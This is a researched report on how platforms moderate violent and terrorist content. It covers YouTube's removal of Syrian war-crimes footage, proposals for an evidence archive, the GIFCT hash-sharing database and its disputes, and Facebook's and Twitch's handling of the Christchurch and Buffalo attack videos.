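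The judges also relied on witness interviews, posts and internal orders from his brigade, and reports by outside organisations. Still, Human Rights Watch describes the case as the first in which such videos played a key role in prompting the court to investigate particular crimes. Alexa Koenig, who directed the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, told BuzzFeed News that video from Facebook was "at the very heart" of it.

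Al-Werfalli's own unit posted some of the footage, and a platform has good reason to remove execution films published by the killers. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would therefore remove this kind of evidence. The investigators had copies because they were following the crimes as they happened, but the court usually starts work years afterwards. The case does not show that YouTube's classifier deprived the court of any evidence, since Facebook is the only site the judges name when they describe the videos.

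Al-Werfalli died in 2021 without facing trial. The court has since made public a warrant for another Libyan, known as Sneidel, who prosecutors say took part in three of the executions, according to L'Orient Today's *The ICC makes public an arrest warrant issued against a Libyan militiaman*.

A Swedish case provides firmer evidence that online video can affect a verdict. Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel, helped kill seven captured soldiers in 2012. He claimed they had first received a lengthy trial. The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, used YouTube videos of the battle and data from a deleted Facebook account to show that the killings took place less than two days after the battle. The court sentenced Sakhanh to life in prison in 2017. Attorps told The Intercept that the removal of such videos worried him as a prosecutor but left him "a bit relieved" as a citizen, because they can also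 disturb people and serve as propaganda.

Between 2007 and early 2020, Human Rights Watch publications linked to at least 5,396 items on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube as evidence of abuses. The organization found that 619 of these items, or 11 percent, were unavailable in April 2020. The error messages rarely explained why, so platforms may have removed some and users may have taken down others.

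Users can have their own reasons to hide evidence. In 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State posted a video of an air strike on what it called a car-bomb factory near Mosul. Basim Razzo, an Iraqi, recognised his home and his brother's in the video. The strike had killed four members of his family. The coalition took the video down after a journalist asked about it, but she and a colleague had saved a copy.

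The organisation was more concerned about material that nobody outside the company ever sees. In the first quarter of 2020, about half of the videos flagged by YouTube's automated systems were removed before anyone watched them. This figure covers every kind of violation, and most of the videos had nothing to do with war. A European war-crimes investigator told Human Rights Watch that a video people have seen nearly always leaves some trace online, such as a comment, and that he can then ask the company for the video. If a platform blocks a video before publication, there may be no trace to follow.

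### How well YouTube's remedies worked

YouTube told The Intercept that it had introduced the classifier badly and should have involved human rights groups more. It promised to correct mistakes quickly and to use them to retrain its staff and software. Its rules already made an exception for violent footage with an educational or documentary purpose. The company advised uploaders to make that purpose clear by explaining the events in their descriptions and tags.

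Reinstatement was by far the most successful of these remedies, recovering hundreds of thousands of videos, but it worked best for people with connections. A manager at Qasioun wrote to YouTube repeatedly through the help button and got no reply. The Idlib Media Center, one of the few groups filming in the last rebel-held province, turned to the Syrian Archive and then recovered only some of its videos. Shaam's channel came back, disappeared again and then returned.

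Restoring a video also depended on its original uploader. Christoph Koettl of Amnesty International asked YouTube to restore a video that a source had described as showing an unlawful killing in Nigeria. YouTube refused, and told The Intercept that in such cases it has to respect the wishes of the person who posted the video. This protects people who have withdrawn a film for their own safety, but it means that nobody can appeal when the uploader has died. Al-Mutez Billah, a Syrian citizen journalist, was 21 when Islamic State executed him for his work. YouTube deleted his channel three years later, in 2017, and a friend told AFP that it had held "an entire archive of our life". A wrongful deletion can be harder to undo than an AI model's wrongful refusal, because the deleted film may have been the only copy, whereas a user who is refused can usually ask again.

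The advice to add context was reasonable for organisations with staff and time, but much less useful to people uploading from a bombed town, and it came too late for films that were already years old. A clear label also did not guarantee that a video would stay online. Al Jaloud and colleagues list a video titled "Tafas: Heavy artillery shelling of the national hospital 11/8/2012" among those that were unavailable. The video that Middle East Eye failed to recover also had a title that described what it appeared to show.

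The documentary exception can protect a witness or journalist who explains why they posted a film. But a killer who posts a film to frighten people has no documentary purpose to declare, even though the film may be the best evidence against him. Al Khatib told the Associated Press that if YouTube removes such videos, "there will be no graphic content but there will be no evidence."

### Proposals for an evidence archive

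Human Rights Watch proposed separating what the public can see from what investigators can obtain. Platforms would still remove dangerous material promptly, but an independent body would keep copies and decide who could use them. Its model is the American system for images of child sexual abuse. Companies there must remove the images but also preserve them and send copies to a private non-profit centre, which may legally store them and alerts the police.

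The proposed archive, by contrast, would have no tie to a particular government and no duty to notify the police. It would work like a research library, open on certain conditions to international courts, journalists and human rights groups as well as national investigators. Selecting material would also be harder, because most countries ban possession of child abuse images whatever the purpose, whereas the significance of war footage depends on its context.

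Such a body would help the International Criminal Court in particular. National police can use warrants to obtain removed posts, but the court cannot compel an American company to hand anything over, so it sometimes asks a member state's police to obtain the posts. In 2020 Facebook opposed Gambia's request for the deleted posts of Myanmar officials for its genocide case against Myanmar, arguing that an American privacy law prohibited the disclosure. Three weeks later Facebook announced that it had lawfully given data to a United Nations investigation into Myanmar. American law therefore restricts such sharing but does not prohibit all of it.

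The strongest objection comes from people who do this work. Writing for Mnemonic in *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media*, Kayyali (2022) opposes saving everything, because a huge store of war footage would contain the faces and names of witnesses, and a hostile government might gain access to it. Kayyali instead asks companies to explain how long they keep removed material and to build a tool through which the court and the United Nations could request it.

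Interest in the idea grew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when members of the US Congress called on platforms to preserve possible evidence. Mnemonic added a Ukrainian archive to those it already had for Syria, Yemen and Sudan. But as of 2026, there appears to be no independent body with a general right to receive what platforms remove.

Investigators therefore still depend heavily on volunteers and small organisations that save videos before they disappear. In July 2019 Nick Waters of Bellingcat found an unusually clear video of a 2015 air strike in Yemen. It had been online for years, but it was gone the next day, and YouTube did not give him a copy. In 2020 he learned that Mnemonic's Yemeni archive had one.

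### The removal of Palestinian groups' channels in 2025

In October 2025 YouTube closed the accounts of three Palestinian human rights organisations, Al-Haq, the Al Mezan Center for Human Rights and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights. The closures removed more than 700 videos, according to TRT World's *YouTube takes down hundreds of Palestinian rights videos after US sanctions*. The US State Department had sanctioned all three organisations a month earlier. Common Dreams reports that the stated reason for the sanctions was their help with the International Criminal Court's investigation of Israelis, which had led to arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant. Both news accounts draw on The Intercept's reporting, so they are not independent confirmation of each other.

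The loss to investigators resembles that of 2017, when a classifier misjudged videos, but here the cause is sanctions. Sanctions apply to the owner of a channel, so YouTube can close the account even if every video on it follows the rules. Several years earlier, according to The New Arab, it had closed channels run by the Syrian government after a news site revealed that they were earning advertising money in breach of American sanctions.

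Neither more accurate software nor clearer captions would have saved the Palestinian groups' videos. An appeal has little chance when YouTube's reviewers have not misjudged the content. The groups would probably need the American government to lift the sanctions or license the service, or a court to intervene. An archive in the United States could face the same restrictions. Human Rights Watch had recommended in 2020 that its proposed archive be based somewhere it could operate without government interference.

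## The industry database of terrorist content fingerprints

When YouTube wrongly removed a Syrian film in 2017, it could still stay up on Facebook or Twitter. But the large platforms had already begun sharing hashes of the terrorist material they took down, so one company's decision could lead another to examine the same file.

The companies had good reason to share fingerprints. In February 2015, Islamic State released a video of its fighters burning a captured Jordanian pilot, Moath al-Kasasbeh, alive. Some major platforms rushed to remove it within hours, while others left it up or allowed stills, according to the researchers Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole in *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy* (GIFCT, 2021), a collection of papers. Each company had to find every slightly different version itself. Smaller services lacked the staff to search and depended almost entirely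 on user reports.

Privacy law restricts what the companies may pass on from their users' accounts, so they could not freely send one another the video, but they could share hashes because nobody can rebuild a file from its hash. In 2016 several of them set up a common database. The next year Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which took over the database. GIFCT became an independent non-profit in 2020 but did not report until two years later that its own staff had finished taking over the database from the member companies (GIFCT, 2022).

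### Growth in members and hashes

GIFCT had 17 members by July 2021 and 33 by the end of 2024. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, seven more joined in 2025: Anthropic, GitHub, Roblox, Snap, SoundCloud, TikTok and 4D Hype. X (formerly Twitter) left that year, leaving 39 members. Applicants must publicly prohibit terrorist activity, handle users' reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit to human rights, among other conditions. Three platforms published their first transparency report in 2025 while GIFCT was helping them meet these conditions.

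GIFCT said X left to concentrate on its own safety work. X had been connected to the database at the end of 2024. Only members have access, so presumably X could no longer use the shared hashes after it left, and the other members could no longer receive any new ones X might have added.

Anthropic's arrival has had less effect on the database. Anthropic is not among the 23 services that GIFCT lists as using the database or connecting to it. Those services deal mainly with what users upload. A chatbot's answer is usually new, so no hash of it exists, though an AI company could still check the files its users upload. For now, membership mainly gives Anthropic research, warnings about attacks, and contact with other companies' safety teams.

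The database contained about 200,000 hashes in 2019 and about 2.4 million at the end of 2025. This twelvefold rise exaggerates how much more material the companies can recognise, because one item can have many hashes, for example when people post edited copies. In 2022 two men in Udaipur, India, filmed themselves killing a man, and material from that murder accounts for 119,764 hashes, about 5 percent of the database.

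GIFCT also counts visually or textually distinct items, and that count has grown far more slowly. It was about 320,000 in July 2021 and 408,000 at the end of 2024. A year later it was still 408,000, although the number of hashes had risen by about 123,500. Much of the hashing in 2025 probably covered more versions of material already in the database, but members also delete old hashes, so new items may have replaced deleted ones.

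### How one member's hash reaches another

Suppose a moderator at a video site finds an Islamic State recruitment film. The site removes the film under its own rules, computes a hash and checks whether the film fits GIFCT's taxonomy, the published criteria for what belongs in the database. If the film fits, the site adds the hash to the database. The site can attach labels for the type of file, the group behind the film and the kind of behaviour it involves, but shares no information about the user who posted it.

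Later someone uploads a copy to a file-sharing service that is also a GIFCT member. The service's software hashes the upload and finds the match. According to GIFCT, a person at the service then looks at the file to confirm it is the same item and applies the service's own rules, so two members can reach opposite decisions about the same film.

But GIFCT says on its website that it does not dictate how members use the hashes, so a member could let its software act on a match before anyone has looked at the file.

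About 92 percent of the hashes carry a label for behaviour. These labels divide as follows.

| Behaviour label | What it covers | Share of labelled hashes, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Glorification | Praise or celebration of attacks after the fact | 76% |
| Graphic violence | Killing, torture or serious injury in terrorist or violent extremist events | 16% |
| Recruitment and instruction | Material that seeks followers or guides them | 6% |
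| Imminent credible threat | Specific threats against civilians or civilian infrastructure | 2% |

Glorification is by far the largest category, and context matters a great deal there, since a news report may use the same clip as a supporter's page. About 13 percent of hashes have a label for a particular attack, sometimes in addition to a behaviour label.

Members can also record whether they agree with a hash's labels and whether they think it belongs in the database. GIFCT and all participating members can see this feedback, according to GIFCT's report for 2024. Nearly all of it expresses agreement, but only about 2 percent of hashes, roughly 48,000, had any feedback at the end of 2025. That left more than 2.3 million without a recorded second opinion. The high rate of agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because members choose which hashes to comment on. A moderator who disagrees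 with a hash may leave the file up without recording the disagreement.

### The dispute over what belongs in the database

Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation that helps platforms deal with terrorist content, says terrorist hash databases are small compared with those for images of child sexual abuse. It says this is partly because whether terrorist material breaks a law or a platform's rules often depends on context. Companies can share hashes usefully only if they trust one another's judgement about what to include, but they had no common definition of terrorism.

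The founders chose the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list to decide which groups' material to include. In practice this meant al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and similar groups. In July 2021, material from listed groups made up 93 percent of the database, and the rest came from three attacks in New Zealand, Germany and the United States.

The manifestos of the far-right killers who attacked Norway in 2011, and Christchurch and El Paso in 2019, therefore did not qualify for the database. The El Paso gunman had cited the Christchurch manifesto as an inspiration. File format was an obstacle as well as the sanctions list, because the database accepted pictures and videos but not PDFs, the format in which manifestos usually circulate.

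GIFCT hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights. Many of the people consulted for the 2021 assessment believed the database reflected a broader bias in counterterrorism, with too much attention to Islamist material and too little to white supremacist material. The consultancy advised GIFCT to add transparency and oversight as it widened the criteria.

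Because of this imbalance, members get less help finding far-right propaganda, and any mistakes in the database disproportionately affect people who post about Muslim countries or in their languages. In *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight*, the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, lists Muslims among the communities more likely to suffer wrongful enforcement.

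#### Longer lists

One remedy is to add more groups. Byman and Meserole compared several ways to do so and found a drawback to each.

| Source of the list | Advantage | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Common ground for the founding companies | Names almost only Islamist groups |
| United Nations and United States | Many members must follow American law anyway | Reflects American foreign policy |
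| Several democracies | Includes more far-right groups | Somebody must choose the democracies, and governments update their lists slowly |
| Governments, companies and civil society | Widest coverage | Some lists include hateful groups that are not violent |

Member companies told GIFCT that they also feared pressure from undemocratic governments, some of which have put journalists, activists and opposition parties on their terrorism lists. Democratic governments' lists can also change quickly with politics. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, a 2026 interview published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the interviewer noted that the Trump administration had designated at least 25 new foreign terrorist organisations in the past year. GIFCT's executive director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, replied that the database can adapt because its criteria no longer depend on whether a group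 is listed.

Even a very good list would miss people who belong to no group. Many recent far-right attackers read an organisation's propaganda but acted alone, and no one on the list wrote their manifestos.

#### Rules about behaviour

The main alternative is to judge the content itself. This would treat a neo-Nazi film and an Islamic State film alike, but it could also flag posts by people who have nothing to do with terrorism. Companies pointed out to GIFCT that instructions for making explosives appear in forums on hunting, military training and fireworks, and that self-defence forums explain how to injure people.

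Byman and Meserole proposed four levels of content. The most serious level includes videos of terrorist violence and material that coordinates an attack. The second is material that glorifies or calls for such violence, the third is extremist ideology that does not mention violence, and the fourth is hateful ideas in general. Their example of the fourth level is a tweet by Michael Flynn, a former senior official in the first Trump administration, that said fear of Muslims was rational. They considered the tweet hateful, but also close enough to mainstream political argument to raise serious free speech problems.

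Byman and Meserole found that rules about behaviour still need a list of groups and people. They would count an online call for violence against a private individual as terrorist content if it came from a violent group such as the Hammerskins, a white supremacist organisation, but not if it came from the victim's angry neighbour, even if the words were identical. For the two lower levels, which contain no call for violence, they thought a clear link to a listed group or person would always be necessary. They therefore recommended common content categories together with a broader list, which GIFCT could build with partners.

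Other contributors, researchers at the University of Queensland and the Australian Muslim Advocacy Network, suggested replacing the simple choice between terrorist and not terrorist with a scale running from ordinary partisanship through fringe movements and violent extremism to terrorism. Companies could match their response to a group's place on the scale and explain which signs put it there. They might then wrongly treat fewer peaceful groups as terrorists. But somebody would have to keep records on lawful fringe movements, which is hard to justify in a system built to counter terrorism.

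#### Material from attacks

GIFCT had already added a third kind of material in 2019, after the Christchurch attack. It now includes pictures and videos that attackers make of their own violence, once it has activated its incident response. This rule does not depend on ideology, and moderators can apply it without deciding whether a group is terrorist. None of the attackers in the first three cases was an Islamist.

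The rule covers only attacks that somebody recorded, and it now extends beyond terrorism. The attack labels include shootings at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, and a high school in Perry, Iowa. GIFCT's criterion is a "terrorist or mass violence" attack, so a killer's film can enter the database even if the killer had no political motive. The Global Network Initiative warns that companies may gradually extend shared signals to purposes with a weaker justification. Including these films is a mild example, since few people would object to removing them. The footage may also be evidence, as in the al-Werfalli case.

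#### What GIFCT changed

In 2021 GIFCT announced three narrow additions to the database: attackers' manifestos, publications carrying a terrorist group's brand, and links that Tech Against Terrorism had flagged. It did not create its own worldwide list, saying it lacked the staff.

These additions have changed the contents very little. At the end of 2025 the database's 408,000 items included about 200 distinct texts, the same number as a year earlier. A small number may be enough for manifestos, which are few, but branded magazines and newsletters appear constantly. GIFCT's figures for the database do not include links, and it planned discussions in 2026 about rules for sharing them.

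It is also harder now to tell whether the Islamist tilt has shrunk. In 2021 the behaviour labels began with the words "UN List", so anyone could add up their shares. GIFCT now gives shares for types of behaviour and for individual attacks, but not for ideology or for groups on the UN list. Glorification made up 77 percent of the database in 2021 and about 76 percent of the labelled hashes in 2025. These figures suggest that the mix of behaviour has barely changed, but they do not show whose attacks the material glorifies.

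### How an error spreads

Suppose that in 2017 a moderator at a large company mistook a Syrian activist's film for Islamic State propaganda, and the company added the film's hash to the database, labeled as glorification. A small file-hosting service later finds the same film in a user's account. Its only available moderator does not read Arabic and knows little about the war. The label comes from a much larger company, so the moderator accepts it and deletes the film.

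The second company's review may fail to catch the first one's mistake. When GIFCT interviewed its members in early 2021, it found that most had small review teams with very few linguists, and many had no terrorism specialist. Such companies benefit most from shared hashes but are the least able to check them. The Global Network Initiative makes the same point about smaller platforms.

Correcting the mistake is harder than spreading it. The activist could win an appeal to the small service while the hash stayed in the database and produced matches on other services. The small service could record its disagreement, but the company that added the hash would normally decide whether to remove it. In 2021, that company also had to check for objections itself. Byman and Meserole asked for better notification and a way to settle disputes between companies. GIFCT's later reports mention another member's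 feedback as one reason a company "may choose" to review and remove a hash.

Removing the hash would prevent new matches, but it would not restore files that other companies had already deleted. Those companies would have to find and reconsider their earlier decisions. If the original company reverses its decision after a user's appeal, it may also need a record that it shared the hash.

Companies also delete their copies of removed material after a time to comply with privacy law. Once the original is gone, the company that added the hash can no longer check what it represents. GIFCT lists this as one reason a member might remove a hash, but does not require members to do so.

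Outsiders can't do the checking for them. Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement have access to the database. A researcher who obtained all of it would see only strings of numbers and their labels. GIFCT doesn't hold the original content either, so an auditor would have to ask each company for it, and some of it would no longer exist.

An archive such as Mnemonic's could partly check the database by hashing its own films and asking whether any of them are in it, since the main program that members use to hash images is public. The archive would not need the companies' copies, and its staff would already know what the films show. GIFCT would have to limit this service to trusted groups, because propagandists would also want to know which of their files the companies recognise.

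Byman and Meserole recommended regular audits by independent experts to look for mistakes and bias. GIFCT's account of the database in its 2025 report describes no such audit. When the CTC interviewer raised the criticism that GIFCT lacks transparency, Fink pointed to its annual reports and its progress on the human rights recommendations. One of those recommendations led to a larger board with two elected seats, which Discord and Twitch won in December 2025. This gives smaller companies more influence, but the board still consists entirely of technology companies. Governments and civil society groups sit on a committee that can only advise.

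### The START review

In 2024 GIFCT asked for outside help with the database. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, led a working group on what the database should include. According to GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups*, the group was to meet about five times between April and October. Participants came from member companies and six government and civil society organisations. START's researchers wrote a report on how members used the database and how well it worked.

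START knew the subject well but was not a detached reviewer. One of its researchers, Erin Miller, had contributed to the 2021 papers. START also says its advice did much to persuade GIFCT to accept manifestos, so in 2024 it was reviewing criteria it had helped shape.

In February 2025, GIFCT (2025) announced that START had made concrete recommendations for improving the database's transparency and accuracy, and promised to implement recommendations throughout the year. The hash-sharing chapter of its 2025 report does not list the recommendations or identify which ones GIFCT carried out.

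Feedback between members is the only area where the published figures allow a comparison. The working group had found barriers that kept members from commenting on hashes, and GIFCT said it would address them. About 2 percent of hashes had feedback both at the end of 2024 and a year later, so any improvement was too small to change the rounded figure.

There is also no sign of new inclusion criteria, and the 2025 report still links to a taxonomy dated December 2022. GIFCT may have made other changes without announcing them, and it plans another working group in 2026 to discuss audio, links and refinements to the database. In 2024, before START finished, members deleted enough outdated hashes to reduce the total slightly, even though the number of distinct items rose by 38,000.

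### Whether AI-generated variants defeat hash matching

Hash matching works because propagandists reuse material. In a 2023 briefing, Tech Against Terrorism warned that generative AI could undermine hash matching by producing large numbers of variants that the stored hashes would not match. The database would then keep growing but match a smaller share of the terrorist content people posted.

Two years later GNET, GIFCT's own research network, found that AI-generated propaganda had so far had limited effect. That is reassuring, but it does not address the warning, which was about detection. A film can escape every filter and still persuade nobody, and a campaign could succeed even if platforms removed most copies, as long as the rest reached the right people.

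In her 2026 interview with CTC, Fink said that generative AI tools have been used to alter terrorist and violent extremist material so that it avoids detection. The 2023 briefing had described a risk, but Fink was describing something that had happened, and she is well placed to know. She gave no figures, however, and did not specify whether the altered files had escaped hash matching, classifiers or human reviewers. Her account is evidence that the problem exists, but it does not show that the problem is common or that the database has become less useful.

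GIFCT's own numbers are also inconclusive. If members were catching many AI-generated variants, the number of hashes per distinct item should rise. It rose from about 5.6 at the end of 2024 to 5.9 a year later, a small change that rounding and deletions could partly explain. These figures exclude variants that nobody catches, so a low number could mean either that few exist or that members are missing them.

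Variants were also common long before the current AI tools. By July 2021, material from the Christchurch attack made up 5 percent of the database, and people had made the copies with ordinary software. AI may make such work faster and cheaper, but a count of variants alone would not show how many were made with AI.

A better test would use a fixed sample of terrorist material, including altered versions found online, and measure each year what share of it the database matched. GIFCT's report gives the number of stored hashes, but not how many matches members find or miss.

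Hash matching cannot recognise entirely new propaganda, whether or not AI made it. If more propaganda is new or heavily altered, platforms will have to rely more on classifiers and accept more mistakes like the removal of the Syrian archives.

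## The Christchurch attack video

Facebook needed both classifiers and hash matching on 15 March 2019, when a white supremacist attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and killed 51 people. He broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live from a camera on his helmet. Nobody could have hashed the broadcast in advance, so only a classifier or a viewer could have caught it. Once people began copying the recording, Facebook had a known video to match the copies against.

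### The live broadcast

*A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, by Facebook vice-president Guy Rosen, is the company's fullest account. The live broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views. The first user report arrived 29 minutes after the broadcast began, 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the recording within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, including the live ones.

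On the day of the attack, Facebook said the police had contacted it "shortly after the livestream commenced", according to Fortune (2019). But the recording was presumably still up when the first user reported it, so it stayed online for at least 29 minutes. Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of the fringe message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, so removing the original could no longer contain it.

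The first report also went into the wrong queue. Facebook prioritized reports about live videos, but once a broadcast had ended it prioritized only reports that mentioned suicide, and this one was filed for a different reason.

Rosen says the classifier failed because a classifier needs many thousands of examples, and few people had ever broadcast a shooting. He also says the footage resembled video games, which many people stream. Neil Potts, a Facebook policy director, told British lawmakers that the gunman's first-person view made detection harder, according to Fortune's *Facebook Executive Testifies on AI Failure to Detect the Christchurch Mosque Shooting* (2019).

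An internal Facebook review from June 2019, later leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, adds another reason. Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* reports that the broadcast scored fairly low on the classifier for graphic violence, and that the company's systems could detect such violations only after five minutes of broadcasting.

A lower threshold might have caught the video. But Rosen says Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day, and attacks like this one happen at most a few times a year, so almost every flag would have been wrong. He feared that reviewers sorting through video game streams would miss a real emergency that they could have reported to the police.

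Facebook instead looked for better training examples, collecting footage from police body cameras, military videos, and recreational and simulated shootings. According to the leaked review, the new system could flag a live-streamed shooting in about 12 seconds. Gizmodo's report gives no false alarm rate, and a flagged broadcast still requires a decision about what to do with it. In 2020 Facebook's systems failed to flag a broadcast that showed the shooting of David Dorn, a retired American police captain.

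Facebook also let users report violence in a live video with one click and barred people from broadcasting for a set period, such as 30 days, after a single serious violation. It decided against delaying every broadcast the way some television stations do. Rosen argued that there were too many broadcasts for a delay to help, and that it would postpone the user reports Facebook relied on. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* also objects that authoritarian governments would demand that companies use the delay to silence dissidents.

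### The copies

In the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies as users tried to upload them, and removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared. The 1.2 million is part of the total of 1.5 million, though some later accounts add it to that total. Matching missed about a fifth of the copies Facebook found. The true share was higher, because neither figure includes copies that nobody found.

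The 4,000 views cover only the original video. Facebook did not publish how many people watched the 300,000 copies or how long they stayed up. Those figures would have shown much more about the harm than the number of removals does.

Rosen attributes the misses to the number of different versions. A core group kept uploading versions altered to avoid detection. Many more people altered the video unintentionally by sharing clips they had recorded from television or websites, and these clips no longer looked enough like the original to be matched. Facebook began comparing soundtracks as well as pictures. Within days it had shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies through the GIFCT database.

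Facebook had been more successful with Islamic State's films, which television channels did not rebroadcast and few ordinary users shared. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Good Morning America that companies had also infiltrated the group's Telegram channels and could block some videos before anyone tried to upload them. He said there was "no equivalent chokepoint" for the Christchurch video.

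Copies kept turning up on Facebook and its sister service, Instagram.

| Time after the attack | Copies found | Who reported them |
|---|---|---|
| Almost seven weeks | 9 | CNN |
| Six months | More than a dozen | NBC News |
| One year | 8 | Tech Transparency Project |

CNN's *Seven weeks later, videos of New Zealand attack still circulating on Facebook* (2019) describes nine videos, some of which had been up since the day of the attack. Tech Transparency Project's *A Year Later, Christchurch Attack Videos Still on Facebook* (2020) describes eight, all of which had been up since that day. By the time of the 2020 report, Facebook said it had removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack.

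The dozen videos still online were few compared with the 4.5 million removed, but outsiders found them by searching and could not examine the whole service. Eric Feinberg, the researcher who found the videos for NBC, said his software had identified 300 to 400 versions on Facebook and Instagram over six months (Solon, 2019, *Six months after Christchurch shootings, videos of attack are still on Facebook*). Facebook's own list had more than 900 versions by then.

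Solon also found that Facebook had automatically covered some of the surviving videos with a warning about violent or graphic content. Its software had evidently detected the violence but not identified the footage as the Christchurch attack. Facebook's rules allow some violent footage behind a warning but banned this video entirely, so the software correctly classified the videos as violent but left them online when they should have been removed.

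### The ban on news excerpts

Facebook designated the shootings as a terrorist attack, which meant users could not praise or support them. It then banned the video itself, even when someone shared it to raise awareness or a news report included only a segment.

Rosen's stated reason is the severity of the footage. His account of how it spread provides a second reason. Television channels and news websites had shown parts of the video and people had copied those broadcasts, so an exception for news would have kept supplying new versions. Rosen also writes that news coverage has to avoid giving attackers "additional amplification for their message of hate".

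The ban also suited hash matching because it covered both news reports and tributes to the killer, so the software did not have to distinguish between them. An exception for journalism would have required people to check the matches while Facebook was blocking an average of 50,000 uploads an hour.

The removals affected people who shared the video for legitimate reasons. Rosen acknowledges that some wanted to denounce the violence, so the 1.5 million removals must include some of their posts, but Facebook has not said how many. Just Security's *Scramble to Erase New Zealand Attack Videos Exposes Pitfalls Too* argues that automated removals of this kind can sacrifice journalism, activism and academic study because they ignore context. YouTube, which at times received a new copy every second, suspended human review of flagged videos. Just Security accepts that this may have been right for Christchurch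 but opposes making it normal practice, especially when companies publish neither error rates nor the number of appeals.

The critics do not identify a news report that the ban suppressed, and journalists could cover the attack without the footage. AFP's *Facebook scrubs 1.5mn Christchurch attack videos but criticism goes viral* (2019) says the news agency confirmed that the video was genuine but did not pass it on to its clients. The danger to evidence was also smaller than in Syria, because the New Zealand police already knew about the recording and Facebook was helping them investigate. The ban was easier to defend than most because it covered one notorious video that investigators could still obtain.

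But editors who decline to show a film are making their own choice, and a platform's ban takes that choice away. A temporary rule can also become routine, though Facebook does not seem to have applied this one to every later case. After a man broadcast a bomb threat for hours in August 2021, the company told Gizmodo it was removing copies of the broadcast except those that condemned the incident, discussed it neutrally or reported it as news.

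### The Christchurch Call

Two months after the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that seventeen governments and eight companies were among its first supporters, and that civil society groups had concerns about the process.

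The Call contains 25 commitments: five for governments, seven for companies and 13 for both. Companies promise "immediate, effective measures" against the spread of terrorist content through live streaming, and regular public reports on what they remove. They also promise an appeals process, including for users whose uploads they refuse. That would cover the people behind the 1.2 million blocked attempts to upload the video. Governments promise to encourage ethical standards in news coverage, a milder approach than Facebook's ban on excerpts.

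The Call's text sets no deadlines, targets or penalties and does not define terrorist content. Governments with different laws can therefore all support it, but outsiders have little to measure a company against. Australia, by contrast, quickly passed a law under which executives could go to prison if their platforms allowed such broadcasts. The Call has continued beyond the emergency that prompted it, and the foundation that now runs it has also developed a benchmark for chatbots.

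### GIFCT's incident response

One joint commitment was to develop a way to respond quickly together after an attack. GIFCT's members created the Content Incident Protocol and first used it in October 2019, when a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) lists four conditions for activating it: an attack is under way, the attacker or an accomplice has streamed or recorded it, the video shows murder or attempted murder, and the video has reached a member's platform or is spreading so widely that it soon will. GIFCT then alerts its members and the affected government and lets members add hashes of the footage to the shared database.

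GIFCT revised the system in September 2025 and now has three types of response. The first is for footage that attackers produce, and is the only one that opens the database to new hashes from the attack. It requires a formal decision by GIFCT's board, which guards against hasty additions but may take time. The second is for attackers who left a large online presence but no footage, and the third is for events that are still unclear.

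GIFCT activated its incident response 14 times in 2025, up from five in 2024. The broader criteria may explain part of the increase, but six activations came before September. GIFCT opened the database to new hashes in only two of the 14 cases, after live-streamed stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, near Moscow. In the other 12, members shared information and warnings. The number of activations therefore mostly reflects how often GIFCT judged that an attack needed a joint response, and doesn't measure how well the response worked.

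### The Buffalo attack three years later

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. He copied the Christchurch attack closely, including the helmet camera and large parts of the manifesto, and livestreamed the shooting on Twitch, which Amazon owns.

| | Christchurch, 2019 | Buffalo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Live audience | Fewer than 200 views | 22 viewers at once, at most 28 in total |
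| End of the broadcast | Ended after 17 minutes without Facebook intervening | Twitch cut it off within two minutes of the first shots |
| Industry response | No protocol existed | GIFCT activated its protocol 2 hours 22 minutes after the attack began |
| Distinct versions shared | More than 800 videos within days | About 130 videos and 740 images in just over 25 hours |
| Largest published view count | About 4,000 for the original on Facebook | More than 3 million for one copy on Streamable |

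Twitch's response was clearly better than Facebook's had been. Hadero (2022) compared Twitch's two minutes with Facebook's 17, which understates the difference because Facebook never interrupted the Christchurch broadcast. Twitch had also improved since 2019, when it carried the Halle attacker's broadcast for 35 minutes and more than 2,000 people watched a recording before it was removed (Fortune, 2019). Twitch's two times aren't directly comparable, though, because the 35 minutes cover the whole Halle broadcast, while the two minutes count only from the start of the violence in Buffalo, which came at the end of a stream that had been running for up to 25 minutes.

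It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better software. Twitch combines software, moderators and user reports, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) noted that the company had not disclosed whether anyone reported the stream.

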